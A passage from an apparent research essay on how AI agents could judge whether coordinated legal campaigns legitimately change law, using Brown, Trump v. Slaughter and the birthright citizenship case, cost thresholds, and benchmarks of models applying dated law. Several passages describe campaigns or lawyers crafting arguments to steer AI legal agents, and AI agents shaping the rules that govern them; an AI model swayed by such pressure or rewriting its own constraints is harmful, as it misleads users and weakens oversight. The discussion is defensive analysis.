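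Stephen Sachs, an American law professor, proposes a stricter test in *Originalism as a Theory of Legal Change* (2015). He argues that law stays in force until somebody changes it in a way that the law itself allows. On his account, American law is the founders' law plus every lawful change since, such as a constitutional amendment. Under this test, a campaign for an amendment is legitimate, but a campaign to have judges announce a new constitutional rule is not, unless the rule had been law all along and earlier judges had missed it. Campaigners nearly always say that it had. To apply the test, an AI would have to decide what the law was at the start, which is usually what the two sides dispute.

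Ronald Dworkin argues in *Law's Empire* (1986) that judges should look for the principles that best fit past decisions and also justify them morally. He compared judges to novelists who each add a chapter to the same book. On this view, a campaign's argument can be correct before any court accepts it, regardless of how many people support it. This is attractive in a case like Brown, but it requires the AI to make its own moral judgment. An AI that does so may act on unorthodox legal conclusions, as O'Keefe and colleagues worry, and may be swayed by whoever argues best.

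Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, thinks Americans have several times changed their Constitution legitimately without following its formal amendment procedure, most recently in the New Deal and the civil rights era. His original account had four stages: a movement signals that it wants a fundamental change, makes a proposal, and wins a long public debate, and then courts and legislatures write the result into law. Balkin, whose view is looser, thinks the Constitution stays legitimate partly because movements and parties can get their legal arguments accepted as plausible, and the losers can try to do the same later. Both treat organised campaigning as a source of legitimacy, provided it is open and lasts long enough for opponents to answer.

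In *Radical Constitutional Change*, Prakash and Sunstein (2025) place constitutional claims on a spectrum from mainstream through extreme and outlandish to unthinkable, and ask how claims move along it. They deliberately take no position on which changes are legitimate. They note that most large shifts in American law lacked the procedural rigour and popular support that some theorists demand. They also find that theories of interpretation do little to hold back change, because people who want a change tend to adopt a theory that permits or requires it. An AI with one fixed test of legitimacy would therefore favour the movements that share its theory, and a well-organised movement could promote the test along with the doctrine.

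Prakash and Sunstein's article also gives reasons not to rely on the involvement of well-connected insiders or the dismay of experts as a warning sign. They argue that no federal constitutional change can happen without some support from legal elites, by which they mean members of Congress, the executive branch, judges, practising lawyers and law professors. Ordinary citizens have no direct way to carry one out. Lawyers who trained under the old doctrine often suffer what the article calls "constitutional vertigo", a dizzying sense that the old order is collapsing, and they see the new doctrine as nothing but power. They feel this about changes that later generations take for granted.

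### Before and after an authoritative ruling

An agent that has to act can avoid some of this theory by asking what stage a campaign has reached.

Before an authoritative ruling, the campaign has arguments and perhaps some support in the lower courts. If a binding precedent answers the question, lower courts must follow it even when they expect the Supreme Court to overrule it. An agent has no obvious reason to claim more freedom than a judge. If no precedent covers the question, as many people thought was the case with the insurance mandate, the agent has to make an estimate.

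Once an independent court with the authority to settle the question has ruled, the new doctrine binds lower courts and the officials it concerns. People who think the decision is wrong may campaign to reverse it, but they can't ignore it in the meantime.

A captured court's rulings look the same as a legitimate court's, down to the seal and the citations, but differ in how the judges came to give them. Useful evidence includes whether the judges hold their seats lawfully, whether the government can punish a judge for ruling against it, and whether the court ever does rule against it on something the government badly wants. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal after 2015 is the usual European example. An AI can examine this evidence without first deciding whether a ruling was right, which is a great advantage because a campaign's opponents will nearly always think it was wrong. Political appointment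 alone does not show capture, since presidents choose every federal judge in the United States and usually choose ones whose views they like.

### The campaign against segregated schools

In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court let Louisiana require separate railway carriages for black and white passengers. States relied on the resulting "separate but equal" doctrine to segregate their schools. The National Constitution Center quotes Prakash and Sunstein as saying that in 1930 it would have been "outlandish" to suggest that the Constitution forbids racial segregation.

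The NAACP, the leading civil rights organisation, set out to challenge segregation through the courts. It commissioned a plan for a litigation campaign in the early 1930s, and in the middle of the decade its chief lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, began with graduate and professional schools. Many Southern states had none for black students, so inequality was easy to prove, and fewer white families would feel threatened by integration at that level. In 1938 the Supreme Court held that Missouri could not meet its duty to provide equal education by paying for a black applicant to study law in another state. In 1950 it ordered the University of Texas to admit a black applicant to its law school, because the state's separate school could not match the original's reputation or the influence of its graduates. Both rulings applied the "separate but equal" doctrine and made it harder to satisfy.

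Thurgood Marshall, Houston's former student, then attacked segregation itself in a group of cases about ordinary schools. His side argued that the Fourteenth Amendment, adopted after the Civil War to guarantee equal protection of the laws, bars states from sorting children by race. They said equal buildings would not help because segregation marked black children as inferior. They supported this with psychological research, including studies in which black children preferred white dolls. The federal government filed a brief supporting them, arguing among other things that segregation damaged the country's standing abroad.

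John W. Davis, a former presidential candidate, defended South Carolina and had a serious legal case. The Congress that proposed the Fourteenth Amendment had allowed segregated schools in Washington, and courts had followed "separate but equal" for more than half a century. States, which had traditionally been responsible for education, had built whole school systems relying on that doctrine. South Carolina was also spending heavily to bring its black schools up to standard, which would have satisfied the doctrine.

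The Court heard *Brown v. Board of Education* twice, found the history of the Fourteenth Amendment inconclusive, and ruled unanimously in 1954 that separate schools are inherently unequal. In 1956, about a hundred Southern members of Congress signed a manifesto calling the decision an abuse of judicial power. Prakash and Sunstein cite Learned Hand, one of the most admired judges of the century, among the critics who thought changes of this kind were not law. Prakash and Sunstein also write that all sides now accept *Brown*, and that people who find it obviously right may be surprised by what lawyers said about it at the time.

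In 1956 Virginia also targeted the campaign itself by extending its rules against soliciting lawsuits to cover the NAACP, which found plaintiffs, supplied lawyers and chose cases to serve a larger plan. The Supreme Court struck this down in *NAACP v. Button* (1963). The justices reasoned that organised litigation was a form of political expression for a group that could not hope to win through elections, and that the First Amendment protected it.

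### The effort against Humphrey's Executor

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer law. Five commissioners run it, and by statute the president may remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt fired a commissioner, William Humphrey, without giving any such reason. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Supreme Court had held in *Myers* (1926) that presidents may fire executive officers at will, but in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) it decided unanimously that Congress could protect FTC commissioners because the agency's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Congress later created dozens of agencies on this model.

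The movement against Humphrey's wanted a "unitary executive", in which everyone who carries out federal law answers to the president. Prakash and Sunstein count it among the shifts that legal elites drove, with the public giving them at most a "permission slip". They also quote Russell Vought, later President Trump's budget director, who in 2022 urged the right to "throw off the precedents and legal paradigms" that he thought had wrongly developed over two centuries. In 1988 the Court upheld job protection for a prosecutor who investigated senior officials, with only Justice Antonin Scalia dissenting, but the majority conceded that the FTC's powers would now count as executive, at least to some degree. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, courts first applied Humphrey's broadly, but more recent decisions narrowed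 it and questioned it in dicta. In December 2025 Chief Justice Roberts called it a "dried husk" in oral argument, and the ABA Journal, a magazine for lawyers, reports that experts had long expected it to fall.

The test case came in March 2025, when President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. He alleged no misconduct and said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. The trial judge treated Humphrey's as binding, and the appeals court said the Supreme Court had already answered this exact question. In September the Supreme Court suspended the trial judge's order and agreed to hear the case. Justice Kagan objected that the majority was handing the president control of the agencies "stay order by stay order", according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*.

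For the next nine months, Slaughter's firing remained in effect even though the precedent had not been overruled. An agent at the FTC that had to decide in October whether to close her account would have found a binding decision that made her removal unlawful and a Supreme Court order that let it take effect. The order governed her case without overruling Humphrey's for everyone else.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court settled the matter by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in one president, who cannot be responsible for subordinates he cannot dismiss. He relied heavily on the First Congress. When it created the first departments in 1789, it replaced wording that seemed to grant the president the power to fire their heads with wording that assumed he already had it. Humphrey's, he wrote, was "a result in search of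 a rationale". It depended on the idea that the FTC exercised no executive power, which the Court had since abandoned. He added that lower courts could not agree on which agencies it protected, and that Congress might have relied on it, but only to take power that belonged to another branch.

In dissent, Justice Sotomayor disputes nearly every step of the majority's argument. She writes that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment. Parliament had often limited the Crown's power to remove officials, and Alexander Hamilton told the public during ratification that the Senate would have to consent to removals. Congress had protected commissioners from dismissal since 1887, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted this. Humphrey's had upheld this same statute. Roberts himself had suggested in a 2020 opinion that Congress could fix a problem with another agency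 by giving it several heads, like the FTC. Sotomayor blames the recent confusion in the lower courts on the Supreme Court's emergency orders.

That last point resembles Balkin's complaint about Barnett's announcement. A court can make a precedent harder to apply by casting doubt on it, then cite that difficulty as a reason to overrule it. But courts also narrow bad precedents gradually because this is less disruptive than overruling them at once, and the NAACP had encouraged the Court to narrow Plessy in much the same way. We therefore can't tell from the sequence alone whether a precedent was bad to begin with.

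### The argument against birthright citizenship

The Fourteenth Amendment grants citizenship to all persons born in the United States "and subject to the jurisdiction thereof". On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the government to stop treating some children born in the country as citizens. The order covered children whose mother was in the country unlawfully or temporarily and whose father was neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Prakash and Sunstein wrote later that year that such an effort might have been unimaginable a decade earlier.

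It did have a precedent of sorts. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026) describes how the State Department began to deny citizenship to some American-born children of foreigners in the 1880s. Several scholars justified this by arguing that only parents domiciled in the United States, meaning that their permanent home was there, could have children subject to its jurisdiction. Francis Wharton, the most prominent of them, added that Chinese people as a population could not be domiciled there. The government used the argument against Wong Kim Ark, who was born in the United States to Chinese parents. It lost in 1898, and the theory survived only in a dissent.

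Its modern supporters argued that the amendment was meant to make citizens of freed slaves, who had no other home, and not to reward a visitor who happened to give birth. They quoted remarks from the 1866 debates that seemed to leave out "temporary sojourners", and pointed to the years when administrations had denied citizenship. They also argued that Wong Kim Ark's case did not cover parents who were in the United States briefly or illegally, because his own parents had been domiciled there. Justice Thomas accepted their view in a dissent that Justice Gorsuch joined. Justice Alito, dissenting separately, would have excluded most children who automatically acquire another nationality at birth. Roll Call's *Supreme Court ends Trump’s birthright citizenship change* (2026) reports that he criticised the majority for extending citizenship to the children of "birth tourists", and thought Congress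 could help people his reading would leave without citizenship.

Roberts, again writing for the majority, traced the clause to an English rule that anyone born under the king's protection was his subject, however briefly the mother had been in the country. Americans kept the rule after independence. The Court departed from it in *Dred Scott* (1857), which denied citizenship to the descendants of slaves, and the amendment restored the rule. "Jurisdiction" meant the power to govern people within the country, and visitors, unlike foreign ambassadors, have to obey American law. Roberts also searched the record for the rival theory and found that the word "domicile" came up twice in the debates on the relevant part of the Civil Rights Act of 1866, the amendment's forerunner, and in only one speech on the citizenship clause, where the subject was state citizenship. At different times, the government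 had told the Court that the American idea of allegiance broke from the British one in the late eighteenth century, in the early nineteenth, or after the Civil War.

The Court struck down the order on 30 June 2026 by six votes to three, but only five justices held that the Constitution itself guarantees these children's citizenship. Justice Kavanaugh, the sixth, thought the order violated an immigration statute, which Congress could amend to create exceptions for them. The National Constitution Center's *In birthright citizenship opinions a major constitutional disagreement* therefore calls the decision "actually 5-4". Most observers had expected seven votes to two, according to the University of Washington.

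So the campaign lost the case but still gained support. Before the ruling, the National Constitution Center had used the president's reading as its example of an off-the-wall interpretation, one that three courts had rejected and only a few academics supported. *Once More the Supreme Court Upholds Birthright Citizenship*, an article in the *California Law Review*, criticizes four justices for now accepting that reading at least in part. Republicans in Congress are still pressing for legislation. None of this changes the answer for an agent that must act today, because the majority's reading is binding. But an AI that measured a legal argument's strength by how many judges agree with it would rate the president's reading much higher than it did in 2024.

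### What coordination shows

All three efforts were coordinated, and each had a long-term aim, capable lawyers and powerful supporters, but the tests of legitimacy do not give the same result for every one.

| Test | Against segregated schools | Against Humphrey's Executor | Against birthright citizenship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart: officials accept it | Yes from 1954 in the federal courts, though many Southern officials resisted for years | Yes from June 2026; for decades Congress and presidents had accepted the opposite | No |
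| Sachs: the law's own rules allow the change | Only if the Fourteenth Amendment already forbade segregation | Only if the original Constitution let presidents fire such officials at will | Only if the citizenship clause already required domicile; five justices found scant evidence |
| Dworkin: it fits and justifies past decisions | Strong on equality, weak on fit with decades of segregation | Fits many decisions since the 1970s but not the practice since 1887 | Poor fit with the common law and the 1898 decision |
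| Ackerman and Balkin: sustained public mobilisation | Yes, though much of it came after the ruling | Little; mostly lawyers and officials | Some political support, but no statute or amendment |

Brown does worse in this table than its present reputation would suggest. A strict reader of Sachs's test might have rejected it in 1954, and Ackerman treats it as the opening signal of a change that the elections and civil rights laws of the 1960s confirmed. Any test strict enough to exclude Slaughter for lacking popular support, or for breaking with long practice, risks excluding Brown on the day it was decided. Coordination is even less useful for separating the three, since the NAACP's campaign was probably the most carefully planned. Coordination gives an AI reason to check whether fifty sources are really one, but it isn't evidence that a change is illegitimate.

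Evidence of capture would have to concern the court itself. Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* that on the day of Slaughter, the justices also ruled against the administration over the firing of a Federal Reserve official. The next day they rejected the president's birthright order, although he had taken the unprecedented step of attending the argument. They had earlier struck down his worldwide tariffs, and Roll Call quotes his complaint that Republican appointees to the Court "don't stick together". A captured court might occasionally rule against its patron for appearances, but the president badly wanted these policies.

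Critics have serious objections to Slaughter. *A President Unbound*, also in the *California Law Review*, argues that the majority gave precedent little if any weight. This criticizes the justices' reasoning, but a court can reason badly and still be independent. Neither decision gives an AI grounds to treat the Court as captured.

### Two errors and their price

An AI that judges whether a new doctrine has legitimately become law can make two mistakes. Wrongful adoption is treating the doctrine as law when it hasn't legitimately become law. An agent that denied passports to the children covered by the birthright order would have made this mistake. Wrongful refusal is rejecting a doctrine that has legitimately become law, as a school board's agent would have done by assigning pupils by race in 1960.

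How sure the AI should be before it acts on a new doctrine depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the change is legitimate, A the cost of wrongful adoption and R the cost of wrongful refusal. Suppose also that a correct decision costs nothing. If the AI acts on the new doctrine, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)A. If it keeps to the old doctrine, its expected cost is pR. Acting on the new doctrine is cheaper when

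(1 − p)A < pR,

which rearranges to

p > A / (A + R).

The right-hand side is the adoption threshold. If wrongful adoption is nine times as bad as wrongful refusal, then A = 9 and R = 1, and the threshold is 0.9. At p = 0.8, adopting the doctrine has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, and refusing it has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the AI should refuse even though the change is probably legitimate. Only the ratio of A to R matters, so doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged.

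An agent that prepares tax returns may find a new court decision that seems to allow a deduction. If it wrongly claims the deduction, its client will owe the tax with interest and perhaps a penalty. If it wrongly leaves the deduction out, the client overpays and can usually ask for a refund. The two mistakes cost similar amounts, and people can correct both. By contrast, wrongly obeying an order to use force against people whom the old law protected can kill them, and nobody can correct that.

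| Decision | A | R | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim a newly allowed tax deduction | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Use deadly force that only the new doctrine permits | 99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Use such force when refusing could also cost lives | 99 | 33 | 0.75 |
| Stop using deadly force that the new doctrine forbids | 1 | 99 | 0.01 |

When the stakes are high, an AI should be cautious about acts that cannot be undone. This doesn't always mean setting a high threshold for accepting a legal change, because sometimes the old doctrine is the one that permits such an act. Until 1985, for example, many American states let police shoot an unarmed burglar who was running away. The Supreme Court then held in *Tennessee v. Garner* that officers may not do this unless they have good reason to think the suspect is dangerous. An armed agent that wrongly accepted this change would let some burglars escape, but one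 that wrongly rejected it would kill people unlawfully.

Some changes are also harder to reverse, so adopting them wrongly does more harm. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority in Slaughter, warned of a ratchet in his separate opinion. Congress can give an agency power by a simple majority, but once the president controls that agency, he can veto any attempt to take the power back. Congress then needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. AI agents could also make a change hard to reverse. If thousands of them across a government adopt a doctrine at once, the offices that worked the old way may no longer exist by the time a court rejects it.

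The formula does not settle who sets A and R. In 1954 a segregationist and the parents of a black child would have disagreed sharply about how bad each mistake was. A campaign can try to influence these judgments as well as the law, for instance by insisting that there is an emergency and that refusal would be a disaster. Whoever sets A and R should therefore set them for whole classes of action before a particular dispute begins, and should not let the agent revise them because of an argument from the person who wants the action taken.

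The probability p is also a problem because setting it seems to require a view on which theory of law is right. Suppose an agent gives 70% of its confidence to Hart's test and 30% to Ackerman's, and concludes that Slaughter clearly passes Hart's and clearly fails Ackerman's. It would set p at 0.7 and, with a threshold of 0.9, refuse to apply a binding Supreme Court decision. The agent would in effect be overruling the justices because philosophers disagree.

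The agent can avoid this problem by setting p differently at each of the three stages. While a binding precedent stands, p should stay close to zero even if everyone expects the precedent to fall, because it remains the law until it is overruled. On an open question, p has to reflect the strength of the arguments, so a campaign can influence it most at this stage. Once a court with authority has ruled, the agent no longer has to decide which theory is correct, only whether the court was independent and what exactly it held. If the agent is 98% sure that the court was independent and, given that, 95% sure that it has read the decision correctly, then p is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93. That is high enough to rely on the new doctrine for the tax return, but too low to use the deadly force that only the new doctrine permits.

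## Anchoring to precedent settled by a reference date

An anchored AI answers from what the courts treated as settled on the reference date, so it never has to judge whether a later change in the law is legitimate. A campaign that starts after that date cannot change the answer, however many briefs it files, but neither can legitimate reform litigation like Thurgood Marshall's.

The law updates "automatically" as legislatures and courts do their ordinary work, which Kolt and colleagues see as an advantage of using it to guide AI. Anchoring gives up that advantage. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) suggests that AI agents may come to make and enforce law as well as obey it, and could then shape the rules that govern them. That risk might justify the loss, because AI agents cannot have influenced a record that ends before AI systems began drafting briefs and opinions.

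### The procedure

Nobody has written down an anchoring rule for AI in detail, but a workable one might run as follows:

1. Fix the reference date.
2. List the courts that count. For an agent in a US federal agency, these might be the Supreme Court and the federal courts of appeals.
3. For each legal question, find the holdings of those courts that were in force on the date.
4. Treat a holding as settled if no listed court that was free to reject it had done so.
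5. Answer from the settled holdings alone. If none of them covers the question, report that the law was unsettled.
6. Check a short list of later changes that override the record, such as new statutes.
7. Move the date only on a schedule announced in advance.

The phrase "free to reject it" keeps a campaign from unsettling a precedent with the help of one sympathetic judge, because a judge who defies a binding Supreme Court decision creates no real dispute about what the law is. A real dispute does exist when two courts of appeals disagree on a question the Supreme Court has never answered. The Supreme Court's own remarks are harder to classify. An anchored AI should keep following a precedent that the justices have criticised but not overruled, as lower courts did with Humphrey's Executor. Otherwise a campaign with sympathetic justices could unsettle a precedent without winning the vote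 to overrule it.

Because the rule concerns precedent, new statutes and constitutional amendments count from the day they take effect. The strict version of anchoring excludes every other legal change after the reference date, even a Supreme Court decision that overrules an earlier one. The anchored AI therefore behaves like a careful lower-court judge until a binding precedent is overruled. It then keeps applying the old precedent, while the judge would follow the new decision.

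### Fixed dates, refreshes and lags

The designer also has to decide whether the reference date moves. It could stay fixed permanently, jump forward every few years when someone updates the record, or trail the present by a constant interval (a rolling lag).

| Variant | How long a legitimate change waits | What a campaign must do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Forever | Win before the date |
| Refresh every five years | Up to five years, 2.5 on average | Be ahead on the day of the refresh |
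| Five-year rolling lag | Five years | Hold its gain for five years |

A refresh has the shortest average wait, but it gives campaigns a deadline. A movement that wins a favourable ruling the month before a refresh gets it into the record almost at once, and its opponents must then wait five years for the next chance to remove it.

Under a rolling five-year lag, a new doctrine should replace the old one only after it has stood continuously for five years. If the AI instead applies whatever was settled exactly five years earlier, it can adopt doctrine that has since been overruled. In *Booth v. Maryland* (1987), the Supreme Court barred juries in death penalty cases from hearing how a murder had affected the victim's family. The Court overruled *Booth* in 1991, but an AI running five years behind would have adopted it in 1992 and applied it until 1996. Similarly, if a campaign won a change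 in doctrine that was reversed within months, the AI would still apply the changed doctrine for that many months, five years later.

With that condition, a campaign has to hold its gain for five years, but everyone who benefits from a legitimate change also has to wait that long. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often bad changes fail within the period. If r is the chance in any year that opponents get an illegitimate doctrine reversed, the chance that it lasts L years is (1 − r)^L. With r = 0.2 and L = 5, this is 0.8^5, or about one in three.

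Now let q be the share of new doctrines that are legitimate, c the cost of ignoring a legitimate one for a year, and K the cost of adopting an illegitimate one. The expected cost per new doctrine is

qcL + (1 − q)(1 − r)^L K.

The table sets c at 1, K at 50 and r at 0.2.

| Lag in years | Cost if 90% of changes are legitimate | Cost if 50% are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 20.5 |
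| 2 | 5.0 | 17.0 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 7.7 |

If most changes are legitimate, a five-year lag is worse than no lag. A long lag is worthwhile only in a legal system where wrongly adopting a change is likely or would be exceptionally harmful.

An r of 0.2 is also far too high for Supreme Court decisions. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* uses a list of all the cases in which the Court has explicitly overruled itself. The list contains 236 pairs of decisions from 1789 to 2025, or about one a year. The Court decides dozens of cases each year, so hardly any are overruled within five years. If r is 0.01, about 95% of illegitimate gains outlast a five-year lag. People also come to rely on a ruling as it ages, which makes it harder to reverse.

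A lag is more useful for lower-court rulings. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites research finding that higher courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions on appeal. An AI that ignored each new ruling until the appeals were over would avoid relying on rulings that are later reversed, and would usually wait much less than five years.

### Reference dates the law already uses

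American law already fixes legal questions to a date in some areas. The closest example to anchoring is habeas corpus, which lets a federal court free a state prisoner or order a retrial if the conviction violated the Constitution. In 1996 Congress restricted this power in cases where a state court has already rejected the prisoner's legal claim on its merits. Under 28 U.S.C. 2254(d)(1), the federal court can then grant relief only if the state court's decision was contrary to "clearly established Federal law, as determined by the Supreme Court", or applied that law unreasonably. Only the Supreme Court's decisions count, and judges have read the provision to cover their holdings but not their dicta.

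The reference date can decide a case, as in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Greene v. Fisher* (2011). In 1993, Eric Greene and four others robbed a grocery store, and one of them shot and killed the owner. Two of the group confessed and implicated Greene. At their joint trial, prosecutors used the confessions but replaced names with phrases such as "this guy" or "blank". An earlier Supreme Court case, *Bruton*, restricts the use of a codefendant's confession against a defendant who cannot question that codefendant. A Pennsylvania appeals court found the replacements sufficient. Nearly three months later, the Supreme Court held in *Gray v. Maryland* that such blanks are not.

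Greene's conviction was not yet final, because he had asked Pennsylvania's highest court to hear his case. The U.S. Supreme Court still ruled against him unanimously. It held that federal courts must measure a state decision against the precedents that existed when the state court made it, and *Gray* was decided after that. Justice Scalia added that the predicament was "of his own creation", because Greene had missed two earlier chances to rely on *Gray*. For example, he could have asked the Supreme Court to review his case directly, and it would almost certainly have sent the case back for reconsideration.

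Critics say this arrangement stunts the law as well as hurting prisoners. In *Initiating a New Constitutional Dialogue*, Shay and Lasch studied Supreme Court petitions and decisions to see how the provision affected constitutional doctrine in criminal cases. If lower federal courts may consult only existing Supreme Court holdings, they can do little to develop new doctrine in these cases. Shay and Lasch therefore think it has become more important for defence lawyers to take state judgments straight to the Supreme Court. In *The demise of habeas corpus and the rise of qualified immunity*, Stephen Reinhardt, a federal appeals judge, makes the broader complaint that limits on both developing and enforcing constitutional rights keep growing. Qualified immunity also has a reference date, since it protects officials from being sued unless the right they violated was clearly established when they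 acted. Defenders of the habeas provision reply that courts should not endlessly reopen cases that other courts have heard fully and fairly.

The criticism would apply more strongly to AI. If anchored systems did much of a country's legal work, they would keep repeating old answers and contribute nothing to the arguments by which doctrine improves. But the habeas date has a narrower use than a reference date would have in an AI agent. Federal courts use it to review decisions that state courts have already made. Pennsylvania's judges still had to follow *Gray* in new trials.

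State tax law offers a more flexible model. Most states that tax income borrow the federal definition of income. In a state with rolling conformity, federal changes apply automatically. A state with static conformity uses the federal code as it stood on a particular date, and the legislature has to vote to move the date. The Tax Policy Center counted 18 static states at the start of 2023, and 18 rolling states plus the District of Columbia. CSG Midwest's *Conform or decouple?* (2026) describes legislatures in static states as opting in to federal changes, and those in rolling states as having to opt out. According to ITEP, a tax research group, rolling conformity keeps state and federal rules aligned but makes tax bills and state revenues less predictable.

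Some states also compromise between the two. COST (2026), a business tax association, reports that Maryland automatically holds back any federal change that would affect its revenue by more than $5 million in the year of enactment. Michigan lets taxpayers choose between the federal tax code as of 1 January 2025 and the current one. Massachusetts normally adopts changes to five business deductions automatically, but its governor sponsored a bill to phase in the latest changes over two years, according to the accounting firm Eide Bailly. An AI could copy Maryland and delay only the legal changes with the largest consequences.

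Virginia used to have rolling conformity to the federal tax code but switched in 2026 to a fixed date of 31 December 2025. This example is more of a warning, because a government that can choose between a moving date and a fixed one may choose whichever suits it at the time. A state is entitled to keep using last year's federal tax code because it sets its own income tax, but an AI agent has no comparable right to keep using last year's constitutional law.

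### Holding a model to a date

The cleanest way to build an anchored AI would be to train it only on text from before the reference date. Economists and historians already do this with small models, so that the models they use to test forecasts can't have learned from later text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) surveys several such projects, including yearly models with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024 and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on nothing written after 1912. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) tested one family of models for leaks by asking them to name US presidents, and no model correctly named a president who first took office after its cutoff. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, trained such models to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

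Text written after the cutoff can still get into the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model with a 1930 cutoff that could name the president in 1936, and notes that even for modern commercial models, the real cutoff often differs from the one the developer reports. Model size is a bigger obstacle. The largest of the yearly models have about 4 billion parameters, which is probably too small for difficult legal work, and retraining a leading model for each reference date would be very expensive.

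A commercial model's training cutoff is a poor substitute for an anchor. The developer picks the date for reasons unrelated to law, and nothing in the process checks which doctrines were settled by then. The training data also include the articles and press releases that a campaign published before the cutoff.

A much cheaper method is to tell a model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this on three models. The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time on questions directly about a later fact, such as who the president is, but only 19.2% of the time when a later event merely affected the answer. For example, a model told to ignore everything after 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will be in 2020, but models often answered 2021, when the Games took place after a pandemic delay. Reasoning models did better on these questions,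 with DeepSeek-R1 at around 70% and OpenAI's o3 at around 50%.

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, improved on this by having the model first restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates. They asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, while telling it to forget everything after a cutoff year no later than the event's. The basic instruction succeeded 72% of the time, and the two extra steps raised this to 89.5%. Telling models to think step by step often made them worse at Olympics-type questions, perhaps because the reasoning brought up the facts they were supposed to ignore.

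Most legal questions resemble the one about the Olympics. People will ask an agent to draft a dismissal letter, and few will ask whether *Slaughter* overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. A model that has read about *Slaughter* may write the letter as if the ruling applied, without mentioning the case.

### Dated document stores

A third method leaves the model unchanged and controls the text it is given. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested this with 312 questions on German statutes. In 115, the statute had changed after the models' training ended. For example, since January 2025 a German tenant has been able to object to an eviction notice by email, whereas the law previously required a signed letter. The other 197 questions described events governed by an earlier version of the law. One concerned a police officer who ordered a blood test of a drunk driver in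 March 2017, a few months before the law allowed officers to do so without a judge's approval.

The system finds the date in the question and removes every version of a statute that was not in force on that date. It then searches the remaining versions for relevant passages and gives them to the model. The table shows how often the models reached the right conclusion from memory, with web search, and with this date-filtered store. The rows for older law exclude questions that involved several provisions.

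| Model | Question | Memory | Web search | Dated store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Law changed after training | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Law changed after training | 24% | 63% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Older law governs | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older law governs | 35% | 64% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Older law governs | 37% | 40% | 50% |

In a smaller test, Prior and colleagues removed the date filter, and accuracy fell substantially. Web search also did noticeably worse on events before late 2014 than on later ones, probably because search engines favour newer pages.

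A developer could anchor an AI by using the same filter with the reference date in place of the date of the events. The filter works as well for keeping a model on outdated law as for finding the correct version. ChatGPT-5.1's results from memory give some idea of what users would then experience. The model applied the law it had learned, got most of the amended provisions wrong, and never declined to answer. An anchored AI should at least tell users which date its law comes from.

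Without a filter, models lean strongly towards newer law. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* tested nine models on Chinese civil judgments from after 2021, when a new Civil Code replaced several older statutes. The models had to name both the right provision and the right version. All nine scored above 70% when the Code applied and below 25% when an older statute did. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the errors came from applying the Code to a case governed by the older law. A short reminder to check when the events happened helped some models a great deal. On cases under the older statutes, GPT-5.4 rose from 24% to 42% at its highest reasoning setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from around 14% to nearly 50%, but Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from about 2% to somewhat over 10%. An instruction to use the old law is therefore a weak anchor by itself.

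It is easy to check whether a statute was in force on a given date, because each version has a start date and usually an end date. *LexKairos* (2026), another benchmark on Chinese law, can therefore use yes-or-no questions, such as whether the Arbitration Law was in force on 25 July 1995. The status of a precedent is harder to determine. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) explains that a later court may overrule a decision, criticise it, or distinguish it by finding that it does not apply to different facts. Lawyers pay for services called citators that track this. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* describes a search tool whose designers decided against including all case law because they could not reliably tell which decisions were still good law. They used past briefs, internal documents and public directives instead.

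Models have had trouble even when a court explicitly overrules a precedent. In *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, each model received the full text of the overruling decision and had to name the case or cases it overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%, but GPT-5 fell to 35% for decisions before 1882. When the question named both cases and asked whether one had overruled the other, GPT-5 wrongly said no for 55 of the 236 pairs, while Gemini answered "unknown" for 131. Both models made no errors when the question reversed the two cases, but they could answer that version from the dates alone. These are 2025 models and newer ones are probably better, but the test left out precedents that courts had narrowed without overruling, which are harder to judge.

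A fixed date has a practical advantage because the record of settled law has to be built only once. Lawyers could check it by hand and publish it, and critics could point out errors. With a rolling lag, somebody has to keep updating and checking the record, and a campaign could try to influence them.

### Official doctrine as a guide

Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, tested how strongly official doctrine steers a model. They expect lawyers to start drafting submissions to trigger a favourable response from an AI that assists a judge. Human judges have to justify their decisions in terms of established doctrine, and the researchers wanted to know whether the same duty would constrain an AI.

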